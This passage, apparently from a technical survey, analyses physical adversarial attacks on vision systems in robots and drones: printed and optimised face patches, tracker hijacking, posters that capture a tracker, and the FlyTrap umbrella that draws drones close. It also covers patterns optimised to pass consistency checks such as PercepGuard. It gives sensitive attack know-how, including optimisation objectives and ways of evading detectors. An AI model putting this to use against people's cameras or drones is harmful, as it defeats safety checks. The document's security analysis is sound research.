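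The size of the print also affects its confidence. For the T-shirt wearer at 2 m, with *s* = 1, the real face lies almost exactly at the body's nose, so its confidence is close to 1. The centre of the print is 135 pixels lower. If its box is 90 by 120 pixels, the diagonal is 150 pixels and the confidence is 0.55. A print the size of a real face, with a diagonal of 75 pixels, would get 0.10. Dividing by face size allows for real faces at different distances, but it also lets a large print lie farther from the nose and get the same confidence. While the real face is visible, the robot should match it to the body and leave the print unmatched. When the wearer covers their face, the robot could match the print instead, unless the programmer sets a higher minimum confidence.

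Matching voices to faces doesn't necessarily stop a robot from mistaking a printed face for a person. PAL Robotics' *Multi-modal matching of faces, bodies and voices* gives an example in which the software reports a person with a face and a body but leaves the voice entry empty. Because a robot has to accept people who aren't speaking, it also accepts a printed face that has no voice.

A life-size poster of a whole person passes both the height check and the pairing check. A person detector trained on photographs will most likely draw a box around the printed body, and the printed face is where a face should be, so pairing it with the body's nose gives a confidence near 1. Both checks test whether a face sits correctly on a body, so detecting the poster requires other evidence, such as a depth measurement showing that the whole figure is flat.

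A portrait showing only a head is a less certain case. If the person detector finds no body, the program of Ibsen and colleagues returns no score, and the robot's programmer has to decide how the robot should treat the face. Rejecting every face without a detected body would exclude many pictures on walls, but also people whose bodies are hidden behind a desk or a sofa. The researchers acknowledge that an attacker might also get past the height check by holding the printed shirt in front of their own face. They propose running an ordinary check of the cropped face whenever the height check finds nothing wrong, but this brings back the ordinary check's error rates for any print at head height.

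## Optimised patches against neural face detectors

Neural detectors found nearly all of the T-shirt portraits, even though nobody had optimised the portraits for a particular detector. An attacker with a copy of the detector can instead compute a pattern from its weights. Most research on such patterns aims to hide a real face, which would make a robot lose the person it is following. Creating a false face uses the same mathematics with the opposite sign, and in one study a patch meant to hide a face was itself detected as a face.

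### Following the gradient

A network's confidence score is a long formula applied to pixel values, so a program can calculate how much the score would change if any one pixel became slightly brighter. The list of these rates of change is the gradient. McCoyd and Wagner's search changed one pixel at a time, but one gradient calculation covers every pixel at once, or 49,152 values for a colour patch of 128 by 128 pixels.

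To hide a face, the program searches for the patch *P* that makes this quantity as small as possible:

*J*(*P*) = E[*S*(*A*(*x*, *P*, *t*))] + *λR*(*P*).

Here *x* is a photograph of a face, and *t* is a set of viewing conditions, such as the patch's position, size, angle and lighting. *A*(*x*, *P*, *t*) is the photograph with the patch pasted in under those conditions, *S* is the detector's score for the real face, and E is the average over many photographs and conditions. *R*(*P*) measures how sharply neighbouring pixels of the patch differ, and *λ* is the weight given to this term. In each step the program replaces *P* with *P* − *η*∇*J*(*P*), where ∇*J* is the gradient and *η* the step size. To create a false face, the program instead raises the score of a box around the patch.

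Researchers call the averaging expectation over transformation. The scores in this example are invented, and the detector accepts a face at 0.7 or more.

| Patch | Facing camera, bright | Head turned | Dim light | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimised on one photograph | 0.05 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.60 |
| Optimised on the average | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.35 |

If the search uses only the first photograph, it selects the first patch, which fails when the wearer turns or the light fades. Using the average across all three conditions selects the second patch, which hides the face in each of them. The average covers only the conditions that the programmer included.

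### Printed patches against MTCNN

Kaziakhmedov, Kireev and colleagues (2019), in *Real-world adversarial attack on MTCNN face detection system*, printed such patches on an ordinary black-and-white printer. MTCNN runs three networks in sequence. The first, P-Net, scans a series of ever smaller copies of the image for faces, using a window of 12 by 12 pixels, and the other two check its detections. A real face has to pass all three networks to be detected, so an attacker who wants to hide it needs to defeat only one, and the researchers chose P-Net. Creating a false face is harder in principle because it also has to pass all three, though nearly every T-shirt portrait did.

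In this white-box attack, the researchers minimised

*L* = Σ*L*clf + *αL*TV + *βL*BLK,

where *L*clf is P-Net's tendency to see a face, added up over three sizes of the image, and *L*TV measures abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels. The optional term *L*BLK penalises black areas, so that a patch on a surgical mask looks less odd. The constants *α* and *β* weight these two terms. For the averaging, the researchers used pictures with different head positions and slightly different light, and they calculated how a flat patch bends over a face.

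P-Net's small window makes it resistant to small marks on a face. A patch that covers a third of the face's width is only about four pixels wide when the face fills the window. P-Net therefore responds to the patch's coarse areas of light and dark, which may be why a cheap printer was good enough.

The researchers then filmed two versions, one with patches on a surgical mask and one with patches on both cheeks, at close, middle and far range. They averaged the results over 1,000 frames for each setting. Both versions made MTCNN miss the face much more often. But the patches worked poorly on people whose pictures were not in the training set, so an attacker would have to make a patch for each wearer.

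### A hiding patch that looks like a face

*Design and Interpretation of Universal Adversarial Patches in Face Detection*, by Xiao Yang, Wei and colleagues, removed that restriction by optimising one patch on the faces in the WIDER FACE training set. Their program pasted it onto the forehead of every face, at about half the width of the face, and only in image files. It maximised

−(1/*N*) Σ log *S*ᵢ,

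where *S*ᵢ is the score of candidate box *i*, and the *N* boxes are those that overlap a real face by more than 0.6. With the logarithm, pushing a score from 0.1 down to 0.01 counts as much as pushing it from 1 to 0.1.

The researchers' starting images were random noise, photographs of objects such as a lemon and a parachute, and photographs of faces. After 100 rounds of training, every patch looked like a face to people, and the detector detected it as a face with a higher score than the real faces. The table gives results for the easiest group of test pictures, counting only detections that score above 0.99.

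| Patch on the forehead | Share of real faces found | Share of detections that are real faces |
|---|---|---|
| None | 73.4% | 99.0% |
| Random noise | 54.9% | 99.1% |
| Ordinary face photographs (three) | 30.2% to 39.5% | 51.8% to 98.4% |
| Optimised, starting from noise | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| Optimised to hide without creating faces | 20.6% | 98.2% |

In the researchers' own figures, pasting on an ordinary face photograph causes a large drop in the share of real faces found, to well below the level for noise, although they write that it causes no significant drop. Optimisation still made a big difference, reducing the share from around a third to almost nothing.

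On the full test set, the detector found 22.5% of the real faces without a patch and 1.4% with the patch optimised from noise. Only 7.3% of its detections were then correct, so it must have reported about 18 false faces for every 100 real ones. Other boxes, presumably around the patches, had mostly replaced the faces it used to find. A robot would keep turning towards the wearer, but because the box would be half as wide as the face, it would drive to half its intended distance from them.

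The best way to hide a face turned out to be adding another. The researchers say this happened because the objective included only boxes around the real face, so the optimisation did nothing to lower the score of the patch's own box. The detector's training probably explains why a second face helps to hide the first. In training, a candidate box counts as background if it overlaps the labelled face by less than 0.4. The patch has a quarter of the area of the face box, so if the patch is treated as the face, a box around the whole head overlaps it by only 0.25. The detector has learned to give such badly fitting boxes low scores.

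When the researchers also penalised high-scoring boxes on the patch itself, the patches stopped looking like faces and caused almost no false detections, but they also hid fewer real faces. Shrinking the best of these patches to 60% of its width let the detector find 62.5% of the faces again.

The threshold of 0.99 probably makes all these patches look stronger than they would be against a robot. The detector missed a quarter of the easy faces even without a patch, and a face whose score dropped from 0.995 to 0.98 counted as hidden, although a robot with a lower threshold would still follow it.

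### Patterns behind the person

A pattern on a wall can affect anyone who stands in front of it, without their having to wear a patch on the forehead. In *Enhancing Remote Adversarial Patch Attacks on Face Detectors with Tiling and Scaling*, Okano, Ito and colleagues (2024) tried to hide faces using patches that did not touch them. This is difficult because face detectors look for very small faces and so rely on small areas of the image, which leaves a patch far from the face with little influence on the detection score.

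Their program separated the person from the background and tiled the whole background with copies of one patch, so some of the pattern was always next to the face. It also scaled the patch to the size of the face, so that the search covered near and distant people. The tests used image files from two collections: indoor videos of people walking, where most faces were small, and press conferences, where most were large.

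| Detector | Small faces still found, of 3,000 | Large faces still found, of 3,315 |
|---|---|---|
| MTCNN | 513 | 3,132 |
| S3FD | 1,967 | 3,227 |
| RetinaFace | 1,947 | 3,147 |

The pattern had little effect on large faces, the kind a robot sees when somebody stands close. The result for small faces is less certain than it looks. The reference faces were those that S3FD had found before the background changed, so any face that MTCNN would have missed anyway counted as hidden. Patches optimised on the large faces also left almost the same number of small ones, at 512, 1,993 and 1,968. Okano and colleagues take this as a sign that scaling made the patch more general. But the numbers are also consistent with any busy background having the same effect, and the researchers report no test with an unoptimised pattern.

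Okano and colleagues wanted the detector to report misplaced boxes, overlapping the real face by 0.3 to 0.6, but S3FD produced only seven false detections on the small faces. They suspect that the search got stuck early, when no box overlapped the face by so little. Minimising the formula they print would also lower the scores of misplaced boxes instead of raising them.

Lee and Kolter's patch, an older method that they tested for comparison, is more relevant to false faces. It maximises the detector's total training error and sits in one place instead of filling the background. With it in place, S3FD still found 2,967 of the 3,000 small faces, but it also reported 38,235 false ones, or about 13 per picture. Average precision fell to 4%, which could only happen if the false faces mostly scored higher than the real ones. A robot that follows the highest-scoring face would then probably turn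 away from the person.

### What printing takes away

Lee and Kolter's patch produced those false faces in image files. Printing a patch can remove most of its effect. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) measured this loss with ordinary objects instead of faces. Without a patch, the detector YOLOv3 had an average confidence of 0.96 in the objects. Patches pasted into the files reduced this to 0.55, but printed versions reduced it only to 0.88. For a second detector, Faster R-CNN, average confidence fell from 0.98 to 0.77 with pasted patches and to 0.93 with printed ones. Printing therefore removed about four fifths of the effect on YOLOv3 and three quarters on Faster R-CNN.

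Face detectors can still miss faces with printed patches designed to account for the camera. Ma, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Got My “Invisibility” Patch*, tested patches on the cheeks of 17 people, using four phones, a laptop and a surveillance camera. In their videos, a detector found the face in all 647 frames without a patch. With a patch, it found the face in 3 of 575 frames at 30 cm, 11 of 645 at 60 cm and 19 of 352 at 90 cm. At 30 frames a second, the 90 cm rate would give a robot between one and two detections per second, probably too few to follow the face smoothly.

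The patches worked less well at greater distances. In good light, six newer detectors all detected a patched face with more confidence at 90 cm than at 60 cm, probably because the camera recorded less of the pattern's detail. Many robots stay at least a metre from people, farther than the distances in these tests. In 2026 InsightFace summarised tests of VIPatch, an attack that combines a printed mask with a bandage-like sticker for infrared cameras. The VIPatch tests covered distances of one to three metres and light from 200 to 12,000 lux, roughly from a dim office to outdoor shade.

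### Detectors the attacker doesn't know

An attacker often doesn't know which detector a robot runs, so Ma and colleagues optimised their patches using three older public detectors rather than the systems they tested. For each detector, they calculated a map of the image areas that contribute most to a detection. They then combined the maps and optimised the patch to shift these areas away from the face. At 60 cm, adding a second detector improved the success rate by 40%, and adding a third improved it by another 12%.

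The patches hid faces from the phones' camera apps, while random patterns of the same kind didn't. In tests with two research detectors, their success rate reached 97.5% at 60 cm. The six newer detectors included RetinaFace, SCRFD and YOLO8Face, which is in the same family as one of the detectors Reachy Mini can use. The patches lowered the detectors' confidence in most conditions, though they were somewhat less effective against YOLO8Face and another detector, DBFace, in good light. The patches failed against the iPhone's face unlocking, which measures the shape of the face with infrared dots.

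The universal patches transferred less completely. The next table uses the same easy pictures and detector as before, but the researchers optimised each patch on a different network.

| Patch optimised on | Share of real faces found | Share of detections that are real faces |
|---|---|---|
| The tested detector | 2.7% | 2.7% |
| SSD | 29.9% | 42.5% |
| RetinaNet | 28.7% | 37.4% |
| Faster R-CNN | 3.8% | 32.9% |

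Noise alone reduced the share of real faces found to 54.9%, so patches optimised on SSD or RetinaNet kept about half of their additional effect over noise when transferred to the tested detector. The patch optimised on Faster R-CNN appeared to transfer much better, but Faster R-CNN contained the tested detector as its first stage, so that patch wasn't attacking an unknown model. The detector also accepted many of the transferred patches as faces, which makes sense if they look like faces to people too.

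Studies from 2026 report stronger transfer for targets other than faces. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026) found that patches worked across several versions of YOLO, and between YOLO and Faster R-CNN. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) optimised each patch on two detectors together and reported large effects on other detectors. Neither study tested face detectors, but together with Ma and colleagues' result they suggest that keeping the model secret gives limited protection.

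All of the printed patches were made to hide a face. Ma and colleagues leave the creation of false faces to future work. An attacker may have little need for optimised false faces, since detectors already respond to ordinary printed portraits. Optimisation would help if the pattern had to look harmless to people, but the universal patches that the detector classified as faces did not look harmless.

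### Why learned detectors have this weakness

Researchers haven't agreed on why neural networks can be fooled, as Guesmi and colleagues note. Goodfellow and colleagues blamed networks' nearly linear response to small changes. Suppose a score is a weighted sum of the pixels, *z* = Σ*w*ᵢ*x*ᵢ. An attacker who changes every pixel by *ε*, up or down according to the sign of its weight, raises the score by *ε*Σ|*w*ᵢ|. This increase grows with the number of pixels, so it can be large even if *ε* is too small to see.

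In Guesmi and colleagues' example, changing each pixel by 0.5 raises the probability of a class from 12% to 82%. This requires *z* to rise by about 3.5, from −2 to 1.5, which takes only seven pixels with weights of 1 or −1. With 7,000 such pixels, changing each by 0.0005 would have the same effect.

The main evidence that networks respond linearly is that a single step along the signs of the gradient often fools them. But Kaziakhmedov and colleagues point out that one step isn't always enough, so the response is only roughly linear. Linearity also doesn't explain much about patches, which change a small area a great deal. Adding up many tiny changes doesn't explain why the result should look like a face.

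In 2019, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues argued in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that networks use patterns that predict the right answer but that people don't notice. They altered pictures slightly so that a network mistook, say, a dog for a cat, and then labelled these pictures "cat". A new network trained only on such pictures still recognised ordinary cats far more often than chance, so the alterations must have contained real information about cats. Nakkiran responded the same year by constructing adversarial examples that contain no such information, so the explanation can't cover every case.

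This account explains transfer well, because detectors trained on similar photographs should learn similar patterns. It fits Ma and colleagues' patches, which don't look like faces and worked on detectors they were not made for. It fits the first universal patches less well, because the detector there responded to a pattern that people use all the time.

Geirhos and colleagues, also in 2019, pointed to networks' preference for texture over shape. Shown the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin, people mostly answered "cat" and networks mostly answered "elephant". Networks trained on pictures with scrambled textures relied more on shape and coped better with many kinds of image noise, though random noise is a much easier test than a computed pattern. Hermann and colleagues later reduced the preference for texture with ordinary changes to the training pictures, such as blur and altered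 colours, so it isn't a fixed property of these networks.

Neural detectors may respond so weakly to faces in sockets and tree bark partly because they rely on texture, and these faces have the right arrangement but not the skin. Ma and colleagues also attribute the success of their patches to misleading textures and edges. But texture can't explain much about small faces, because P-Net's window of 12 by 12 pixels has hardly any room for it, and printed patches still defeated P-Net.

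Shared predictive patterns are the best-supported of these explanations for face detectors, mainly because of the evidence on transfer. The face-like patches probably result from something more specific, the way detectors learn to choose between overlapping boxes. Researchers could test this by retraining a detector without penalising boxes that fit a face badly and checking whether the optimised patch still comes to resemble a face.

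## Posters and umbrellas that mislead a following robot

A robot's tracker, the software that links detections from frame to frame, filters out brief errors, but some attacks use its memory to make an error last or grow. *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro, 2026) describes the same difference for surveillance cameras. Hiding a person in one frame may achieve little if the system recovers their identity over time, while a corrupted track can leave a lasting false path.

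### How a tracker links frames

Trackers that follow several objects usually run the detector on every frame and match each new box to an existing track by overlap, measured as intersection over union. If a face 90 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways between frames, its old and new boxes share 80 pixels of a combined width of 100, an overlap of 0.8. Matching is therefore easy as long as faces move slowly and stay apart. When there are several faces, the program pairs boxes with tracks to get the highest total overlap.

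Faster movement requires prediction. A Kalman filter stores an estimated position *x* and a velocity *v*, in pixels per frame, for each track. In every new frame it predicts the position *x* + *v* and then corrects this with the centre *z* of the matched box:

new *x* = (*x* + *v*) + *K*(*z* − *x* − *v*).

The filter corrects the velocity in a similar way. The factor *K* lies between 0 and 1. The programmer makes it small if they expect noisy detections, so that the filter gives more weight to the predicted position. When the detector misses a face, the program can use the predicted position instead. *Image based Eye Gaze Tracking and its Applications* (2019) describes a cascade-based face tracker that does this.

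The tracker also needs rules for starting and dropping a track. *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2019) gives recommended values for 30 frames a second. A track starts after the detector has found the object in 6 consecutive frames and ends after 60 frames without a match. Systems in use often have lower values.

A single-object tracker needs no detector once it has started. It stores a picture of the target, called the template, and searches each new frame for the best match near the target's last position. Many drones follow people this way. The user marks a person on the screen, and the drone can then follow them even from behind, where a face detector would find nothing.

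### Why a poster outlasts a person

Suppose a face-following robot processes 30 frames a second and drops a track after five misses. *Unsupervised Learning of Face Representations* (2018), which describes a way to collect faces from videos, used the same limit but counted only sampled frames. If somebody looks away for a third of a second, the robot misses their face ten times, drops their track, and treats them as a new face when they look back. The face on a poster never turns away, so the robot keeps tracking it. A robot programmed to favor the face it has followed longest will therefore turn to the poster.

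Raising the limit to 60 misses would keep the person's track for two seconds, but it would also keep the poster's track while somebody walks in front of the poster.

The next table shows how the rules affect the tracking of false faces that the detector finds at different rates. It assumes 30 frames a second, a track that starts after six detections in a row and ends after five misses in a row, and detection results that are independent from frame to frame.

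| Share of frames with a detection | Average wait for a track | Average time until the track ends |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 hours | 0.2 seconds |
| 50% | 4 seconds | 2 seconds |
| 70% | 0.8 seconds | 20 seconds |
| 97% | 0.2 seconds | 16 days |

A false positive that flickers in a tenth of the frames almost never gets a track, as intended. But a cascade detected McCoyd and Wagner's dotted patterns on a tablet 70% and 97% of the time, so these would get a track in less than a second. Real misses come in clusters, so tracks end sooner than in the table. This shortens the tracks of people more than those of posters, because a turned head causes many misses in a row.

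Smoothing doesn't remove a printed face either. With *K* = 0.3 and no velocity, if a track jumps from a person to a poster, the distance between the smoothed position and the poster shrinks by 30% in each frame. After ten frames less than 3% of it is left, so the filter delays the robot's turn by a fraction of a second.

### Adding up near-detections

A tracker's memory can even turn a rejected drawing into an accepted one. *Real-time AdaBoost cascade face tracker based on likelihood map and optical flow* (Ranftl, Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues, 2017) describes a tracker designed to stop a Viola-Jones cascade from losing people who turn their heads or pass behind something. Every window that passes at least 15 of the cascade's 20 stages adds its number of passed stages to a map of the image, and the program counts an area as a face where the total exceeds 65.

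The cascade normally runs only on every 20th frame. In between, the program updates the map using optical flow, an estimate of how far each pixel has shifted since the last frame. When the cascade runs again, the program averages the old and new maps with equal weight.

On 45 short videos of people moving their heads, this tracker found the face in 93.7% of frames, compared with 86.8% for the ordinary cascade. Its box jittered by 0.9 pixels per frame, compared with 1.5 for the cascade. The neural detector MTCNN found the face in 99.2% of frames but took about ten times as long, even on a more powerful laptop.

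Suppose a drawing produces six overlapping windows that each pass 18 stages. An ordinary cascade rejects all six in every frame. In the map, their stage counts add up to 108. The program averages this with an empty map and gets 54, which is too low to count as a face, so it runs the cascade again on the next frame. There it averages 54 with another 108 and gets 81, which is high enough for the drawing to count as a face.

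Ranftl and colleagues present this effect as an advantage, since a real face that passes 17, 18 or 19 stages several times also reaches a high value. They didn't test drawings, and each of their videos showed one real person. The tracker produced more false positives in the videos where the cascade often missed the face. Without fresh detections, the map drifted away from the person while the program kept reporting a face.

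### Displacing a track with a few frames

Jia and colleagues studied the camera software of self-driving cars, which uses overlap matching and Kalman filters. The tracker keeps predicting a car's position after the detector loses it, so a pattern has to hide the car from the detector for 60 frames in a row to delete it from the tracker's list. They conclude that such an attack needs a success rate of at least 98%, which no published attack had reached. Even that figure is optimistic, because a pattern with a 59 in 60 chance of working in each frame, independently of the others, has only a 36% chance of working in 60 frames in a row.

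Tracker hijacking is an attack that displaces a car's track. It hides the car's real bounding box and creates a false one slightly to the side, close enough for the tracker to match it to the track. The tracker's filter treats the shift as movement and gives the track a false velocity, so the track moves away from the car by itself.

A calculation with invented numbers shows why a few frames are enough to mislead the tracker. The real box is 100 pixels wide and stands still, and the tracker accepts matches with an overlap of at least 0.3. The filter adds 60% of any position error to the position and 30% to the velocity. A false box 50 pixels to the side overlaps the track by 0.33, so the tracker accepts it. The track moves 30 pixels and gains a velocity of 15 pixels per frame. If the real box returns in the next frame, the prediction is 45 pixels off, the overlap is 0.38, and the track recovers.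 If the real box is missing for one more frame, the prediction is 60 pixels off, the overlap is 0.25, and the tracker no longer matches the real box to the track.

In the experiments, the attack needed two to three altered frames on average. With three frames it succeeded nearly every time, while an attack that only hid the car succeeded at most 25% of the time. A single frame worked in 50% or 30% of cases, depending on the filter's setting for detection noise. With the recommended settings, the false track could then last two seconds, and the real car had no track for a fifth of a second.

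These results come from 20 clips that Jia and colleagues picked from 100 recorded drives. They altered the image files and left printed patches to future work. Because the drives were recorded, the car couldn't react to the altered images, so the tests don't show how the error would develop if the car's response changed what its camera saw next.

A face-following robot's response would probably depend on how it picks its target. A robot that stays with one track would turn to follow an empty position for up to two seconds, perhaps long enough for the person to leave the camera's view. A robot that picks the largest face the detector has just confirmed would return to the person as soon as they had a new track.

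Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2023) point out in *F&F Attack* that an attack on the matching step may also have to be redesigned for each tracker. They went back to fooling the detector, making it miss real objects and report false ones. Physical tests are rare in this field. Li and colleagues' survey lists seven attacks on trackers, five of which alter image files. It classes the other two as physical but gives only a driving simulator and recorded road scenes as their test data.

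### Posters that keep the tracker's box

In *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, Wiyatno and Xu (2019) computed colourful posters that make a single-object tracker lose a person who walks past them. The posters don't look like a person to human viewers. The attack is white-box and targets GOTURN, a neural network that compares two frames. If the person's last bounding box was *w* pixels wide and *h* high, the tracker crops a 2*w* by 2*h* area around it from the previous frame, as the template, and the same area from the current frame. The network then outputs the corners of the new box.

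Two properties of GOTURN make the poster more effective. The tracker outputs only a position, so it can't indicate that the person has gone. Its template also always comes from the previous frame, so if the box slips onto the poster, the next template shows the poster and the next search covers the area around it. Once the person has walked out of that area, the tracker can't find them again.

The person fills about a quarter of the search area and hides part of the poster, so whatever part remains visible has to fool the tracker. Wiyatno and Xu therefore optimised the pattern over many simulated scenes with different positions, lighting and backgrounds. The simulated targets were three people and two humanoid robots. The poster measured 2.6 by 2 metres outdoors and half that size in a simulated coffee shop.

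To measure the poster's effect, the researchers ran the tracker twice on each scene, once with the computed poster and once with an ordinary picture, and compared how well its boxes overlapped the real target. They needed the ordinary picture as a control because a tracker may lose people in front of any busy background.

They report that posters computed entirely in simulation also misled real cameras and robots. It helped that they assumed a matte surface in distant, sun-like light and used a colour target to adjust their lighting model before each real test.

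With the tracker's box stuck on a wall, a robot steered by it would stop following the person and stay pointed at the wall, much as a face-following robot does with a printed face. Posters can therefore also mislead robots that don't look for faces.

### An umbrella that shrinks the box

Losing the person is often harmless, because the operator can select them again. *FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025), prepared for the security conference NDSS in February 2026, instead describes an attack meant to bring a drone dangerously close. The targeted drones track the whole person, so the face needn't be visible.

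Such a drone flies forwards or backwards to keep the tracker's box around the person at its starting size. When the person opens a printed umbrella and points it at the drone, the box shrinks to part of the pattern, and the drone flies closer to make the box larger again.

Suppose a drone is following a person 1.7 m tall from 12 m away, and the pattern on the person's umbrella shrinks the tracking box to a part of the umbrella 0.4 m high. The drone approaches until that part looks as tall as the person did, which happens at 12 × 0.4/1.7, or 2.8 m. A pattern that always keeps the box the same size on the umbrella therefore makes the drone stop at a certain distance, as a small printed face does.

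The full version of FlyTrap removes this limit. Xie and colleagues optimised the pattern over simulated views from shorter and shorter distances, so that the box shrinks to smaller parts of the pattern as the drone approaches, and the stopping point moves closer too. The tracker contributes to this because it bases the size of its search area on the last box. As the box shrinks, so does the search area, and other people fall outside it. In one recorded scene, a passer-by walked close to the umbrella, and the box stayed on the pattern.

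The researchers first pasted patterns onto an umbrella in recorded videos. These tests are open-loop, meaning that the drone's reaction doesn't change the next frame. A frame counted as a success if the tracker's box lay entirely on the umbrella, covered no more than a set share of the umbrella's area and had a confidence score above a set threshold. The table gives the average over nine shares and nine thresholds. MixFormer is a recent tracker, and the other three are versions of an older one, SiamRPN.

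| Tracker | Photograph of the target | Pattern without progressive shrinking | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| MixFormer | 46.3% | 42.0% | 78.7% |
| SiamRPN, AlexNet | 37.2% | 17.0% | 35.6% |
| SiamRPN, ResNet | 24.9% | 44.3% | 50.8% |
| SiamRPN, MobileNet | 35.5% | 32.1% | 49.1% |
| Average | 36.0% | 33.9% | 53.6% |

Xie and colleagues write that their attack consistently beats the photograph, but the AlexNet figures contradict this. On average, the photograph also did slightly better than the optimised pattern without progressive shrinking. A small picture of the right person closely matches the template, so a tracker searching for that person is likely to accept it.

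The photograph's weakness is that somebody has to make it for the occasion. In videos with a different person and place, its success rate was only 12.6%, against 34.0% for the full method. Optimisation would therefore help someone preparing for an unknown drone in an unknown place more than the overall averages suggest.

These percentages don't translate directly into distances. The distance depends on the width of the box, and halving a box's area reduces its width only to 71%. If the umbrella and the person were the same size, a box covering half the umbrella's area would make the drone stop at 71% of its original distance, whereas Xie and colleagues say that such a box would halve it.

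### Tests on real drones

The researchers built their own drone for a closed-loop test. For safety, an operator carried it forward by hand, rather than letting it fly towards anyone, until the tracker's box regained its original size. They repeated this from seven starting distances between 6 and 12 m.

The drone came within 0.5 m of the umbrella in every trial when the full method was used against its tracker, which was either MixFormer or the ResNet version of SiamRPN. It never came that close with any of the four trackers when the attack left out progressive shrinking. This fits the idea of a stopping distance and is the best evidence that the full method works as intended.

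The success rates at longer range are less informative. Every pattern brought the drone within 9 m, the range of a net gun, in all trials, but if the starting distances were a metre apart, four of the seven were already within that range. The trials also used the same person and place as the videos used to optimise the patterns. Someone held the drone, so it couldn't overshoot, tilt in the wind or lose sight of the umbrella by turning too fast.

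The team then flew three commercial drones, ten times each, without knowing what trackers they used.

| Drone | Starting distance | Came within 9 m | Came within 6 m | Came within 0.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DJI Mini 4 Pro | 12 m | 6 flights | 3 flights | none |
| DJI Neo | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 6 flights |
| HoverAir X1 | about 2 m | started closer | started closer | 8 flights |

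In one flight, the controller's screen showed the Mini 4 Pro's tracking box on a small part of the pattern while the drone flew forward at 5 metres per second and descended at 2.5. The researchers also caught a Mini 4 Pro with a net gun and knocked down a HoverAir with the umbrella.

Xie and colleagues suspect that the two light drones crashed because, unlike the Mini 4 Pro, they don't check the tracker's state. The starting distances could explain the difference just as well. The light drones had to fly only 1.5 m to reach the umbrella, while the Mini 4 Pro had to fly 11.5 m.

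Only one of the umbrellas fooled the commercial drones, whose tracking software was unknown. It carried the MixFormer pattern made without progressive shrinking, in which people can make out a standing figure. The full method's umbrellas failed on these drones, although they had brought the hand-carried drone closest. The tests between known trackers showed a similar difference. Patterns made without progressive shrinking, including this one, had an average success rate of 13.1% on trackers they weren't made for, compared with 4.0% for the full method's patterns.

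A plain black umbrella had no effect on any of the commercial drones in ten tests, so simply covering the person is not enough. Another umbrella with a similar range of brightness also failed. But the researchers report no flights with a printed photograph of a person. The successful pattern looked like a person, so an ordinary picture might have worked too, and the flights don't show how much the optimisation contributed.

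Aiming the umbrella is not difficult. In simulation, the pattern still worked when the umbrella was about 10 degrees off, and it became much weaker only at around 30. In a survey with pictures of nine umbrellas, 10 out of 200 people chose this one as the most suspicious. Each person could choose only one, so more people may have found it odd.

Whether this counts as an attack depends on who is flying the drone. Police forces and stalkers both use tracking drones, and Xie and colleagues point out that a stalker's victim could use the umbrella in self-defence.

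### Checks for consistency

When a tracker follows a pattern instead of a person, its output may show signs of the error, such as a box that isn't shaped like a person. Xie and colleagues tested three published checks for such signs, all developed for self-driving cars. They tested each check on ordinary tracking and on FlyTrap, and also optimised new patterns to pass two of the checks.

PercepGuard uses only the tracker's boxes. A small neural network classifies the tracked object from the shape and movement of the last ten boxes, and PercepGuard raises an alarm if the result isn't a pedestrian. VOGUES compares the tracker's box with that of a separate object detector and also checks whether the person's posture changes plausibly over time. The table gives the alarm rates, averaged over the four trackers.

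| Situation | PercepGuard | VOGUES |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tracking | 0.7% | 3.7% |
| Ordinary umbrella | not reported | 66.3% |
| FlyTrap | 60.7% | 88.8% |
| FlyTrap designed to pass the check | 2.8% | 52.4% |

The PercepGuard defence seems useful only against an attacker who doesn't know about it. It relies on the shape of the bounding box, which the pattern controls, so the researchers could optimise the pattern to produce a box with the proportions of a person. This reduced the attack's open-loop success rate against MixFormer only slightly, from 78.7% to 76.8%.

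VOGUES was harder to pass because the pattern has to fool the tracker, the detector and the posture estimate at the same time. Although an alarm rate of 52.4% would still give a drone plenty of warning, an ordinary umbrella sets off the alarm even more often, so the alarm mostly indicates an umbrella rather than an attack. That may not matter for a hobby drone, which could hover until its owner closes the umbrella, but anyone could use an umbrella to stop a security drone that did the same.

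The VOGUES result also depends on Xie and colleagues' reconstruction of the check. The original was designed for several objects at once, and its posture model wasn't public, so they adapted the check and trained a new posture model.

The third check, VisionGuard, raises an alarm when the vehicle's speed departs from what a statistical model predicts. This should expose an attack that works in some frames and fails in others, because the vehicle would jerk. FlyTrap never triggered the alarm at any setting the team tried, although ordinary tracking sometimes did. A plausible reason is that the tracker's box changes gradually, so the drone approaches as smoothly as if the person were walking away. But the evidence is one simulated attack and one simulated ordinary flight, each about 13 seconds long.

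The team ran the PercepGuard and VOGUES tests on recorded videos. They didn't print the patterns designed to pass these checks or try them on the commercial drones. A pattern that has to meet several requirements at once may lose more of its effect when printed than a simple one.

Defences inside the tracking network are even less developed. Xie and colleagues discuss certified robustness, which mathematically guarantees that limited changes to an image can't alter the result by more than a fixed amount, and adversarial training, which adds attack patterns to the training data. Existing versions mostly protect networks that classify images, and the researchers know of none for single-object trackers. Altering each frame before the tracker processes it doesn't help much, because an attacker can account for such alterations when optimising the pattern.

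One existing defence was made for trackers, but it targets small changes to image files and repeats a gradient calculation on every frame, which Xie and colleagues consider too slow for a drone. Slow processing also makes tracking worse, because the person moves farther between processed frames.

Dela Cruz and colleagues recommend combining several partial defences and testing them with different cameras and distances, because a defence that works with one camera often fails with another. The three checks in the FlyTrap tests relied on the camera image or the drone's own motion, and none measured the distance to the umbrella.

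## Checking depth and physical size

FlyTrap's umbrella works by shrinking the tracker's box from a whole person to a small part of the pattern. If the drone measured its distance to the umbrella, its program could convert the box from pixels to metres and raise an alarm when a target 1.7 m tall suddenly measures 0.4 m. The same calculation works for faces. It suits robots better than most defences do, because many robots already avoid obstacles with a depth camera, which measures the distance to the surface at each pixel.

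### From pixels to centimetres

A robot with an ordinary camera assumes the width of a face and infers its distance. With a depth camera it can measure the distance *Z* and work out the width:

*W* = *wZ*/*f*,

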